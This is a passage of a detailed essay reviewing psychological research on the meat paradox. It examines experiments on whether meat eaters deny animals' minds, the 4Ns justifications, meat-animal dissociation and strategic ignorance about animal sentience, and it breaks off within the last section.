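# The meat paradox: caring about animals while eating them

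## What is the meat paradox, and how was it first tested?

The meat paradox is the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian coined the term in 2010 and proposed that people cope by coming to see the animals they eat as having less of a mind and a weaker claim to moral concern. Psychologists have been testing that explanation since then, and also whether most meat eaters feel any conflict in the first place.

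Most people eat meat. *Resolving the meat-paradox* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2017) puts the share of meat eaters at about 97% in the United States and 60% in India, one of the least meat-eating countries. Concern for animals is also common, though less widespread than the literature tends to imply. *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox* (Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 1,024 Americans in which 54% were very or somewhat concerned about the welfare of animals in food production. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* (May and Kumar, 2022) cites another American survey, in which some 60 to 70% of respondents reported discomfort with the way the food industry uses animals. Only about 5% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, which means many people must eat meat despite objecting to how it is produced.

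### Is it a paradox?

The puzzle comes down to three claims that one person may accept together:

- Harming animals is wrong.
- Producing meat requires harming animals.
- I eat meat.

Anyone who accepts all of them seems bound to conclude that they take part in something wrong. They can stop eating meat, or they can change a belief, perhaps deciding that animals hardly suffer, that their suffering counts for little, or that meat is natural, normal, necessary or too nice to give up. They can also keep their beliefs and their diet and put up with the strain. *Ethical meat*, an article on respect for farm animals, quotes a philosopher who thinks a virtuous omnivore can "accept the resulting tension".

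The meat paradox is not strictly a paradox, because the three claims can all be true, just as it can be true that smoking is harmful and that I smoke. Jaquet makes this comparison in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* and calls the meat eater's problem a "practical inconsistency", meaning that conduct clashes with belief. Jaquet also states the moral belief more carefully, suggesting that most meat eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily and also think that they do not need meat, or not so much of it. A person who gives up either belief is no longer inconsistent in this way.

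Many people may never have held the beliefs at all. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that meat eaters know they are doing wrong and carry on because society lets them. A reply to Huemer, Cato Unbound's *The Conscience of an Omnivore* (2020), raises the simpler possibility that most meat eaters don't think it is wrong. The word "harm" is broad enough to allow such disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* treats controlling, hurting and killing animals as separate possible wrongs. Someone who objects to hurting a pig but not to killing it painlessly can eat pork from a good farm without contradiction. *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (2025) examines a related defence, that animals from high-welfare farms would otherwise never have lived, and concludes that even its best version has important limits. These defences cover only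 meat from farms that treat animals well. May and Kumar point out that factory farms routinely subject animals to intense confinement, mutilation and untreated illness, even where the death is fairly painless.

Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for knowing what is right and acting against it. Aaltola (2019), in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, distinguishes this from the meat paradox. The akratic omnivore has judged that eating meat is indefensible but eats it anyway. Someone experiencing the meat paradox may not have made that judgement and may only be acting against a fondness for animals. Aaltola adds that many omnivores are in neither state, because they believe their feelings and their reasons both support what they eat.

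May and Kumar likewise think that weakness of will explains only some meat eating and that many consumers are simply unconvinced. But they argue that people who at first find the argument against factory farming compelling tend to develop doubts later, partly because they would like it to be wrong. There is a puzzle if people think eating meat is harmless because they do it, but not if they eat meat because they sincerely think it harmless. Which is true is a psychological question, and people are unlikely to settle it by introspection.

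### What a psychological conflict would look like

Bastian and Loughnan define the paradox as an "apparent psychological conflict" between a taste for meat and a moral response to animal suffering. So whether people feel a strain and do something to relieve it matters more than whether the three claims are logically consistent.

The theory behind this is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. People feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct, and they try to reduce it. Bastian and Loughnan think the conflict over meat is more serious than a mismatch of attitudes, because harming others is hard to reconcile with seeing oneself as a moral person. The discomfort should be greatest when people have chosen freely and feel responsible for the result. Bastian and Loughnan expect most people to change their opinion of cows rather than their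 lifelong diet, because the opinion is much easier to change.

Albert Bandura's related idea of moral disengagement refers to ways of thinking that stop people from applying their moral standards to their own conduct. They may tell themselves that an authority required the act, or that their own share in a collective harm is negligible. A meat eater who disengages in this way can sincerely object to cruelty because they don't apply that objection to their own eating.

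Opinions about animals' minds are a good place to look for such manoeuvres, because they bear directly on moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Bastian and Loughnan observe that smashing a rock wrongs nobody, because a rock cannot suffer. Psychologists use the term mind attribution for how far a person credits a being with mental capacities, usually rated on a scale from 1 to 7. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions: experience, which covers capacities such as pain and fear, and agency, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports that, in their data, distress at the thought of having to harm a character was more closely related to its perceived experience than to its perceived agency. A meat eater seeking relief would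 therefore gain more by doubting that a cow feels pain than by doubting that it makes plans.

A finding that meat eaters rate cows low on the capacity for experience would not show that eating meat changes beliefs, since they might eat cows because they already thought this. Even an experiment in which eating meat lowers the ratings would not show that discomfort caused the change. According to Gradidge and colleagues, direct evidence would have to measure discomfort, bad mood or bodily arousal, and show that a reminder of the conflict raises it and that the change of belief follows from it. They reviewed 73 articles published up to May 2020 and judged that 70 supported the paradox, but only five did so directly, by measuring dissonance. The 70 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the review included only articles that explored ways of reducing dissonance.

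Three articles in the review seemed to count against the dissonance theory. In one, people held conflicting views about meat without apparent discomfort. In another, environmental researchers gave coherent reasons for eating it, and in the third, people seemed genuinely unaware of its harm to health and the environment. Gradidge and colleagues reply that all of this could be dissonance reduction. That may be so, but if ignorance, calm and good reasons can all count as signs of dissonance, then studies that don't measure discomfort directly can hardly count against the theory, and the support they give it is weaker as a result.

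### Beef or nuts: the experiment of 2010

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) reported the first experiment in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, a four-page communication in the journal *Appetite*. They gave some participants dried beef to eat and others dried nuts. According to an account that one of the researchers later wrote for The Conversation, the snacks were beef jerky and cashews, and the participants believed they were taking part in a consumer study. After eating, the participants marked all the animals they thought deserved moral concern. Then they looked at a picture of a cow, rated its mental capacities and judged its moral status.

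Participants who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. The result for the cow's mind was weaker. According to the abstract, eating meat "indirectly reduced" the mental states that participants ascribed to the cow, meaning those a creature needs in order to suffer. An indirect effect is a chain of statistical associations. If eating beef lowers one rating, and people who give a low first rating also tend to give a low second one, then eating beef can have an indirect effect on the second rating even if beef eaters and nut eaters barely differ on it on average.

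Most retellings drop the qualification. An article in The Conversation says beef eaters "rated the cow as having fewer mental capacities" than nut eaters did. *The Psychology of Eating Animals* (2014), a review by the same three researchers, Loughnan, Bastian and Haslam, says they rated the cow as less capable of suffering, and Jaquet relies on this version in a philosophical argument. The error matters because the theory became famous for mind denial, which means attributing less mind to others when doing so serves one's own interests, while the experiment directly found a withdrawal of moral concern.

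It also left the cause of that withdrawal open. Eating beef implicates the eater in the death of a cow and also brings to mind that cows are food, and either could have lowered the ratings. Gradidge and colleagues do not list the study among the five articles with direct evidence of dissonance.

### The tree kangaroo

A year later, two of the three researchers worked with Boyka Bratanova to try to separate these. For *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011), they wanted an animal that participants had never eaten and whose death could not make them feel guilty. They chose Bennett's tree kangaroo and described it as living in Papua New Guinea. Eighty Americans, recruited online for a study of "Distant Nations", each read one of four descriptions. None reported ever having visited Papua New Guinea.

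| Description | Readers | Do locals eat it? | Does it die? | Do people kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 21 | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Accidental death | 19 | No | Yes, storms knock it out of trees | No |
| Collected meat | 19 | Yes | Yes, storms knock it out of trees | No |
| Hunted meat | 21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two descriptions of the kangaroo as food also mentioned local cooking methods that keep the meat tender and flavourful. Afterwards, the readers completed five open sentences about the animal, such as "The tree kangaroo is...". They then rated, from 1 to 10, how much it would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

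Both descriptions of the animal as food lowered readers' ratings of its capacity to suffer, compared with the plain description (p < .01 for each comparison). Scientific American Mind put the ratings at about nine out of ten without the food description and close to seven with it. Death by itself made no detectable difference (p = .76), and neither did human responsibility for it (p = .84). With about twenty readers per group, the study could reliably detect only large differences (around 0.9 standard deviations), so it may have missed a modest effect of killing.

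The evidence for an effect on moral concern was weaker. Bratanova and colleagues pooled the two food descriptions, compared them with the other two, and found only a marginal drop in how far readers thought the animal deserved moral treatment (β = −0.187, p = .097). They relied on a mediation analysis, which splits this total effect into an indirect effect through perceived suffering and a remainder. The food description lowered perceived suffering (β = −0.403), and perceived suffering predicted moral concern (β = 0.511). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.206, leaving a negligible remainder of 0.019. These results fit the idea that people care less about a food animal because they think it suffers less, but they cannot establish that order. Readers gave both ratings in one sitting, so a drop in concern could equally have lowered the suffering rating. The 2010 experiment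 found the opposite pattern, with a direct effect on moral concern and only an indirect one on mind.

Guilt alone should not have changed the ratings of the tree kangaroo, because dissonance normally requires choice, personal action and immediate consequences, and an American reading about dinner in Papua New Guinea has none of these. Bratanova and colleagues suggest that once people categorize an animal as food, they attend to what matters in food, such as taste and tenderness, and stop considering its capacity to suffer. The open sentences support this explanation, since readers of the food descriptions referred to the kangaroo as food 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 times for the other readers.

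A shift of attention may not be enough to explain the result either. It explains well why people wouldn't think of suffering unprompted, but these readers were asked about suffering directly and still gave lower answers. The researchers note that a shift of attention should affect every quality irrelevant to food, including fur colour, but they did not test for that. They also did not report what their participants ate. Americans who eat beef might well defend eating animals in general, even on behalf of strangers, in which case motivation could still be part of the explanation.

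Later writers have tended to explain the finding by dissonance, the theory it was meant to qualify. In 2014 Loughnan and colleagues still held that self-serving motives could not account for everything. By 2017 Bastian and Loughnan listed categorisation as one way people reduce dissonance, and Gradidge and colleagues class describing an animal as edible as a trigger of dissonance. Neither interpretation follows from an experiment designed to exclude dissonance. To isolate the eater's own motive, an experimenter has to use an animal that everyone already regards as food and vary only whether the participant is about to eat it, as Bastian, Loughnan and two colleagues did in a study published in 2012.

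## Do meat eaters deny animals' minds so that they can go on eating them?

Several experiments, including a large replication, have found that meat eaters tend to credit a cow or sheep with slightly less of a mind when they learn it will be slaughtered for food. It is less certain that they do this so that they can go on eating meat. The best evidence for that motive is an experiment in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), which nobody seems to have repeated.

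### Lamb or apples

Bastian and colleagues recruited 128 Australian students for what they called a study of consumer behaviour. The students first filled in what looked like an unrelated pilot survey, rating a grazing cow or sheep on 18 mental capacities. About twenty minutes later they saw a list of foods, some of them meat. They could either agree to eat whatever the researchers gave them or spend fifteen minutes crossing out the letter e in a passage of text. The researchers offered the tedious alternative so that students who stayed would feel they had chosen freely, as dissonance theory requires. Eight students did not want to eat meat and dropped out.

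The remaining 120 students wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. One group expected to taste the meat afterwards and the other an apple. While the experimenter went to fetch plates, the students rated the animal they had written about, which was the one they had not rated earlier.

The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 on the seven-point scale among those about to eat meat, and from 4.40 to 4.38 among those about to eat an apple. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = .009). Both groups had agreed to eat meat if asked, had thought about the animal as a source of meat and had rated the animals at the same points in the session, but only the first group expected to eat meat.

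Bastian and colleagues also concluded that lowering the rating made people feel better, but the evidence for this is thin. The students about to eat meat reported slightly more negative mood than the others (2.03 against 1.84), a difference that could easily be chance (p = .321). The researchers say they expected no difference, because the meat group had already been able to relieve its discomfort by rating the animal. They rely instead on an indirect effect. Students who expected to eat meat lowered their mind ratings more (β = .24), and students who lowered their ratings more reported less negative mood (β = −.23). Multiplying the two gives about −0.055, a small reduction in negative mood. The published confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.25, excludes zero but has the opposite sign, presumably because of a coding or reporting error.

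The link between ratings and mood is only a correlation, and guilt may have stopped some people from lowering their ratings. The researchers measured mood once, after the second rating, so they could not tell whether it improved. A better test would let only half the diners rate the animal before reporting their mood. Without that comparison, the theory fits either result, because equal moods can count as successful relief and worse moods as dissonance.

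*Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports two studies of American meat eaters that looked for the same link between denying animals' minds and feeling less bad. In the first, the link was in the predicted direction but not significant (a correlation of .14, p = .068). The second measured mood before and after a reminder of slaughter, and people who lowered their ratings of animals' minds more had a smaller rise in bad mood (a correlation of .20, p = .002). This is somewhat better evidence that denying animals' minds brings relief, but it doesn't establish which causes which.

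### Bound for slaughter

Most of the later research has followed a simpler experiment from the 2012 article. Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a picture of a cow or a sheep on grass and told them it would move between paddocks and graze. After five minutes on another task, the students saw the other animal, also on grass, and read that it would be taken to an abattoir, killed, butchered and sold in supermarkets. Across 15 mental capacities, they rated the grazing animal 4.30 on average and the one bound for slaughter 4.08 (p = .002). A group of 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost the same, at 5.06 and 5.07.

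"Denial" is a strong word, because even the animal due to be killed scored just above the midpoint of the scale, so the average meat eater did not think it mindless. The gap between meat eaters and vegetarians was also more than three times as large as the effect of the reminder. Bastian and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly, since the vegetarians were older and were recruited around a vegetarian restaurant on campus. They suggest that small discomforts over a lifetime could gradually give meat eaters a low opinion of farm animals, which would then prevent further discomfort. That is possible, but the gap would also arise if people who think highly of animals are more likely to stop eating them.

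*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment online as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods before data collection. Its 959 American meat eaters rated the grazing animal 4.81 and the one bound for slaughter 4.66 (p < .001). With a sample this large, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

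The lower ratings could still have come from the order of the questions. In both the original experiment and the replication, people always rated the grazing animal first. If they gave lower ratings the second time because they were bored or had become more cautious, for example, the result would look exactly like mind denial. Jacobs and colleagues found that it didn't matter which species came first, but this check cannot separate the effect of the slaughter description from the effect of coming second.

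The vegetarians' results are some evidence against an order effect, because they answered in the same order and their ratings did not shift. But Bastian and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two groups' shifts differed, and vegetarians may have firmer opinions about farm animals, which would make them less likely to shift for any reason. Buttlar and Pauer (2026) add in *Disentangling the meat paradox* that vegetarians can also feel conflicted about meat, since many of them occasionally eat it. This makes them a less clear comparison group, although someone with no plans to eat meat still has less to excuse. The students waiting for apples are better evidence against an order effect, because they also rated a second animal and did not rate it lower.

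Tan and colleagues dealt with the problem by varying the order. In their first study, 311 people chose a meat dish to cook in the coming week. They then rated a cow or pig standing in a field and one being processed for meat, in either order, with personality questionnaires in between. The average rating was 4.84 for the animal in the field and 4.64 for the one being processed (p = .002), and the order made no detectable difference.

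In their second study, they went back to a fixed order and compared two kinds of reminder. Pictures of slaughter lowered the average by 0.18 points (p = .03). When people saw the animal in the field and only read that it was about to be slaughtered, the average fell by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = .32). The difference between the two reminders was not significant either (p = .15), so the study doesn't show that people need to see the slaughter. But the written reminder more closely matched the 2012 experiment, and its sample of 115 people was probably large enough to detect a drop of the size Jacobs and colleagues found.

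The wording of the question may be part of the reason. In the earlier experiments people rated the particular animal they had read about, whereas Tan and colleagues asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general. The list of capacities included joy, happiness and planning, and a participant might reasonably think that an animal on its way to the slaughterhouse has less joy ahead of it without changing their opinion of cows. This cannot be the full explanation, since the pictures also lowered ratings of cows and pigs in general, but it could have inflated the earlier results.

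### How large is the drop?

The replication found an effect almost the same size as the one in Tan and colleagues' first study, although its published effect size is twice as large, 0.30 against 0.15. Both figures are Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. When the same people give both ratings, researchers can divide the difference by the spread of the ratings themselves or by the spread in how much each person's rating changed. People disagree widely about how much of a mind a cow has, but most of them change their own answer only a little, so dividing by the spread of the changes tends to give a bigger number.

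Jacobs and colleagues did this for their own result and for the 2012 one, which they put at 0.40. Tan and colleagues' figure matches the result of dividing by the ordinary spread of ratings. All the results can be put on that scale by dividing the difference between the two ratings by the square root of the average of their squared standard deviations. For the 2012 experiment, this square root is √((0.82² + 0.86²) / 2) = 0.84, and the drop of 0.22 points divided by 0.84 is 0.26.

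| Experiment | People | Drop in points | Ordinary spread | Drop ÷ spread | Published d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, pictures of slaughter | 117 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Tan and colleagues, text only | 115 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

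An effect of 0.15 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a grazing animal will be higher than a random rating of an animal bound for slaughter about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the reminder did nothing. Such a small shift could still matter if the effects of repeated reminders added up over the years, but none of these experiments followed people for longer than a session.

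### Who credits animals with less mind?

The 2012 article also reports a study in which 63 meat-eating students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities and said how willing they would be to eat each one. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (r = −.42), the worse they expected to feel about eating it (r = .77), and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (r = .80). Jacobs and colleagues found almost the same correlations (−.45, .80 and .83).

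They got the first correlation, −.45, by averaging everyone's answers for each animal and comparing the 32 animals. When they instead averaged each person's answers across animals and compared the 959 people, the correlation between mind and willingness to eat was only −.06.

Both can be true. Suppose Ann rates a dog's mind at 6 and a prawn's at 3, while Ben rates them at 5 and 2. Both would eat the prawn but not the dog, so the animal they eat is the one they rate lower. Yet Ben, who sees less mind in animals than Ann does, is no keener to eat them. We should also expect the correlation across people to be weaker because each person's score rested on only eight randomly chosen animals, while each animal's score was averaged over hundreds of people, which removes much of the noise.

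The comparison between people tests the mind-denial theory more directly, and it offers almost no support. The comparison between animals is easy to explain without denial. Prawns probably do have simpler minds than dogs, and many cultures have taboos against eating pets and primates. The result also depends on which animals the researchers choose. Florian Lange, a reviewer whose comments appear with *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"* (Chambers, 2024), asked whether 30 invertebrates would have given the same result. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a 2019 study by Possidónio and colleagues, which used mostly mammals and birds, found no link between mind and edibility. Recruiting more people does little to fix this. The replication had fifteen times as many participants as the original, but its confidence interval (−.69 to −.12) was about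 as wide because it still used only 32 animals.

The dissonance theory predicts that the meat eaters who care most about animals will lower their ratings of animals' minds most when reminded of slaughter, because people who don't care have no conflict to resolve. Tan and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. In their first study, neither solidarity with animals (p = .63) nor empathy for them (p = .43) predicted a larger drop, and neither did compassion in the second (p = .43). Commitment to eating meat did predict a larger drop in the second study (p = .015), consistent with the theory, but not in the first (p = .22).

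This is weak evidence against the theory. When the average effect is so small, it takes a very large sample to show that it is stronger in some people than in others. Tan and colleagues also suggest that people who care a great deal may give up meat, and so not be in the sample, or may go on eating it and stay conflicted.

### Is the motive to keep eating meat?

People may rate an animal's mind lower for reasons other than excusing themselves for eating it. Bastian and colleagues consider whether thinking about an animal's body as a product might make people treat it as an object, with no conflict involved, and whether people might see less mind in any victim of harm. They answer both by pointing to the group waiting for apples, who wrote the same essay about turning animals into meat but did not lower their ratings. This is a good answer for that experiment, but the work using slaughter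 descriptions had no such control group, and that is the work later researchers repeated.

The results of the two experiments are also somewhat in tension. Reading about slaughter lowered the ratings of students who were not about to eat anything, while writing about meat production had no effect on students about to eat an apple. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could avoid words like "butchered", and that the prospect of eating an apple eased their guilt about eating meat. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results and did not test them.

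Categorising the animal as food, which was enough to lower ratings of the tree kangaroo, is harder to rule out as an explanation. Everyone in the lamb-and-apples experiment thought about meat and could see the roast, but only one group was about to taste it. Expecting to eat lamb might make people see the sheep as food more than writing about lamb does. The experiment therefore shows that the prospect of eating matters, but not that people want to excuse themselves. Researchers could test this by having people expect to eat meat whose production harmed no animal, since they would have the same appetite but nothing to excuse.

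Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. This could affect the slaughter experiments, because people rate a grazing animal and then one bound for slaughter on the same list, and the replication left out the five-minute task between the two ratings. Jacobs and colleagues think that leaving it out should have made people more aware of being inconsistent, and so less likely to change their answers. It could equally have made the purpose of the study easier to guess. But many people would surely suppose that a description of slaughter was meant to arouse sympathy, and would raise their ratings to oblige. In the lamb-and-apples experiment, the researchers disguised the ratings as a separate survey, and no participant guessed the purpose when asked afterwards.

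According to *A comparison study of meat eaters and non-meat eaters on mind attribution* (2019), meat eaters credit the animals people eat with less mind than pets, while people who don't eat meat make hardly any distinction. Meat eaters may be exaggerating the minds of pets rather than playing down the minds of the animals they eat. In *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues tested people's memory for information about animals, where answers are plainly right or wrong. Shortly after reading the information, meat eaters correctly remembered more of what suggested that companion animals have minds than of what suggested that they lack them, but showed no such bias for food animals.

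In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found that vegetarians and vegans saw greater mental capacities than omnivores did in most categories of animal, including animals that people don't eat. A general regard for animals would explain this better than a need to justify eating meat.

The results of Ioannidou, Francis and Stewart-Knox (2024), in *Minding some animals but not others*, are harder to explain without a motive. Pescatarians, who eat fish but no other meat, attributed less mind to aquatic animals than other dietary groups did. That belief might be why they eat fish. But pescatarians and vegetarians also judged dairy cows differently from beef cows, in ways that suited what they consumed, and a belief about what cows are like cannot explain a difference between two groups of cows. *Unpalatable truths* also links commitment to eating meat with avoiding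 information about the minds of food animals, but not about those of companion animals. These findings are correlational, so they cannot establish cause, but they fit a self-serving motive better than boredom or an order effect.

The lamb-and-apples experiment is still the most direct test, but researchers have done surprisingly little to replicate it. FORRT's *Don't Mind Meat?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the work of Jacobs and colleagues, who left that experiment out. Tan and colleagues had everyone choose a meat dish, so they could not compare people who expected to eat meat with people who didn't. Buttlar and Pauer's review still lists mind denial among the prominent ways of coping with dissonance, citing the 2012 article. I would put more weight on the experiment if someone repeated it with several hundred people.

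Even if the idea of mind denial holds up, meat eaters may resort to it only occasionally. Bastian and colleagues accept that many feel no dissonance when they eat meat, and that those who do can dismiss the inconsistency as trivial or remind themselves that meat is part of their culture, without playing down the animal's mind.

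## How else do people justify eating meat or avoid thinking about it?

Besides doubting that a cow has much of a mind, meat eaters can respond to their unease in other ways, which Bastian and Loughnan sort into three kinds. They can play down the harm, for example by believing that farms slaughter animals humanely. They can play down their responsibility for it, for example by saying that people have to eat meat. And they can protect their self-image, for example by underreporting how much meat they eat or expressing horror at people who eat dogs.

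Bastian and Loughnan suggest that people work through these strategies in a "cascade of denial", trying another only when the last one fails. Someone convinced that chickens feel nothing, for example, doesn't also need to argue that eating them is unavoidable.

They also think most people rarely need any of this, because habit and social norms keep the conflict from arising. People who justify eating meat become more committed to it, and in time they eat it without seeing it as a choice. Others see them do so without qualms, conclude that nobody minds, and eat meat too. The evidence for this comes largely from other behaviour. In one experiment, habitual popcorn eaters in a cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. In another, people who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, and believed they had just killed some, went on to kill more and felt better for it. These findings make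 the account plausible, but they don't show that people who now eat meat calmly were once uncomfortable with it, since people who never saw anything wrong with eating meat would be just as calm.

### The 4Ns

The psychologist Melanie Joy proposed that people defend eating meat as natural, normal and necessary. In *Rationalizing meat consumption*, Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015) added "nice" and called the set the 4Ns. They asked 176 meat-eating students at the University of Pennsylvania and 107 American adults recruited online to give three reasons why it is "OK" to eat meat. The researchers based their categories on the students' answers, and coders then sorted both groups' answers into them. The 4Ns covered 83% of the students' answers and 91% of the online group's.

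Bastian and Loughnan give the shares for three of the Ns, as ranges across the two groups. The rest of the table follows from the totals and from how Piazza and colleagues rank the answers. The example for "nice" comes from a Lancaster University press release (2015).

| Justification | Example | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | "Humans need meat to survive" | 36% | 42% |
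| Natural | "Humans are carnivores" | 17% | 23% |
| Nice | "It's delicious" | about 18–20% | about 14–16% |
| Normal | "Society says it's okay" | 10–12% | 10–12% |
| Anything else | | 17% | 9% |

Piazza recalls in *Why People Love Animals Yet Continue to Eat Them* that people also quite often said farms treat and kill animals humanely, or that they themselves bought only "humane" meat.

Piazza and colleagues measured how strongly people hold these views with 16 statements, four for each N, which people rate from 1 to 7. In a sample from the University of Melbourne, omnivores averaged 4.06, close to the 4 that means "neither agree nor disagree". People who limited their meat averaged 2.58, and vegetarians and vegans 1.82. In a later sample of 236 Americans, most of them omnivores, "nice" had the highest average (5.02) and "necessary" the lowest (4.16), although people in the earlier studies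 had volunteered necessity most often. Perhaps people offer necessity because it is the best excuse, even if they only half believe it. Or they may mean something milder than the scale's statement that "Human beings need to eat meat".

People who agreed more with the 4Ns ate meat more often, felt moral concern for fewer animals and credited cows with less mind. The last result doesn't fit well with the cascade of denial. If seeing little mind in cows makes other excuses unnecessary, the people who see the least should need the 4Ns least, but they endorsed them most. The cascade describes what a person does in the moment, so a comparison between people can't refute it, but people do seem to accumulate excuses rather than use only as many as they need.

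Piazza and colleagues also argue that the 4Ns relieve guilt. Among 57 omnivores who had some misgivings about animal products, stronger endorsement of the 4Ns went with less guilt about their choices (r = −.40), though not with significantly less discomfort (r = −.16, p = .246). But someone who sincerely thinks they must eat meat to stay healthy has little to feel guilty about in the first place.

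### Reasons and rationalisations

A rationalisation is a belief that someone holds because it excuses their behaviour, whether or not it is true. Of the four Ns, "necessary" is the easiest to check. Piazza and colleagues cite the American Dietetic Association, among others, against the idea that people cannot get enough protein without meat. But a person who learned that idea at school may be mistaken rather than rationalising. We would have better grounds for suspecting rationalisation if they kept repeating the idea after seeing the evidence, or switched at once to another N.

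Eating meat may well be "natural" in the sense that humans evolved to do it, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Piazza and colleagues point out that opponents of women's suffrage appealed to nature too. Being "normal" doesn't justify it either, since most people can be wrong. Many people probably do eat meat because it is "nice", but that is a defence only if the pleasure outweighs what happens to the animal. Piazza and colleagues compare it to defending sexism on the grounds that men enjoy it, though they concede that the comparison doesn't work against someone who does not care about farm animals' suffering at all.

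The best evidence of rationalisation is that people who accept one of the four Ns tend to accept them all. Scores on the four correlate at between .69 and .81, and in a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, the 16 statements measure more or less a single attitude. Whether meat is delicious has no bearing on whether the body needs it, so people who judged each claim on its merits should agree with some and reject others more often than they do. Piazza and colleagues call this "myside bias", the habit of finding that all the arguments favour one's own side. But the pattern doesn't require guilt, since people who have always thought meat was fine may agree with anything said in its favour.

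### Keeping the animal out of mind

People use all these justifications to answer a thought they have already had. Gradidge and colleagues describe a framework by the psychologist Hank Rothgerber in which people can also prevent the discomfort by blocking reminders that would trigger it. The two approaches seem to suit different people. In a sample of 192 Americans, Piazza and colleagues found that endorsing the 4Ns was unrelated to avoiding thoughts about where meat comes from (r = −.04). Women avoided these thoughts more than men did and endorsed the 4Ns less.

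Dissociation means keeping the thought of meat apart from the thought of the animal. Kunst and Hohle (2016), in *Meat eaters by dissociation*, tested whether the presentation of meat helps people do this. Participants saw a chicken whole, in pieces or minced, and felt less empathy for the animal when the meat was more processed. Removing the head from a whole roast pig reduced people's empathy and disgust and made them more willing to eat it. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Meat Eaters By Dissociation*, a menu that listed "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork" made people less willing to eat the meat, but only marginally more likely to choose a vegetarian dish.

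Benningstad, Rothgerber and Kunst (2024), in *Development of the Passive and Active Meat-Animal Dissociation Scale (MADS)*, repeated the roast pig test with 628 Americans. The head again made people less willing to eat the meat, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). But it had no detectable effect on their dissociation scores, which should have changed if the head put people off by making them associate meat with animals. The scale may not be sensitive enough to detect a change, because its items describe general habits ("Animals rarely come to mind when I eat meat"), which one photograph is unlikely to alter. Alternatively, people may just find a severed head off-putting.

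More ordinary cuts of meat have given weaker results. In *A Matter of Preparation*, Buttlar, Hahn and Chambon (2025) analysed the reactions of 1,189 American meat eaters, each of whom had seen one of 80 pictures of meat. The meat was raw or cooked, and either in recognisable cuts or chopped and minced. Chopping and mincing lowered compassion but had no detectable effect on the desire to eat the dish (p = .593). Cooking raised that desire and reduced disgust, anger and feelings of conflict, and the researchers suggest that it may be the main way in which preparing meat prevents conflict. That conclusion seems premature, because people were asked whether they would like to eat the food "right now", and hardly anyone wants to eat raw chicken, whatever they think about the chicken's life. The compassion results are also hard to interpret, because the question did not specify compassion for whom,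 and people who reported more of it were keener to eat the dish.

The scale that Benningstad and colleagues developed is more useful for telling people apart. It separates passive dissociation, in which animals simply don't come to mind, from active dissociation, in which people make an effort not to think about them, for instance by avoiding meat that visibly reminds them of an animal. Among 300 Americans the two were unrelated (r = −.01), and they went with opposite attitudes:

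- People high in passive dissociation had less empathy, ate fewer vegetarian meals and were less interested in cutting down on meat for the animals' sake.
- People high in active dissociation had more empathy and were more interested in cutting down for that reason.

Among 231 meat industry workers, those who actively dissociated more reported more stress at work (r = .36) and a stronger desire to leave (r = .26). So active dissociation looks like a way of coping with a conflict, though not a very successful one. Passive dissociation could be the habit that Bastian and Loughnan describe, but it could equally be a lack of interest in animals.

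### Avoiding evidence, and discounting it

People can also avoid learning about farm animals at all. *Unpalatable truths* reports five studies of strategic ignorance, which here means avoiding information that challenges eating meat but not similar information that doesn't. In the first, 311 British meat eaters said how much they would rather not know about the sentience of food animals. Those more committed to eating meat tended to be keener not to know (r = .26).

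The next two studies offered a total of 429 people articles about clever or stupid pigs and dogs. Interest in the articles about clever pigs was 0.15 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of commitment to meat. Commitment made no detectable difference to interest in clever dogs or stupid pigs, which suggests that the committed meat eaters weren't simply uninterested in animals or in pigs.

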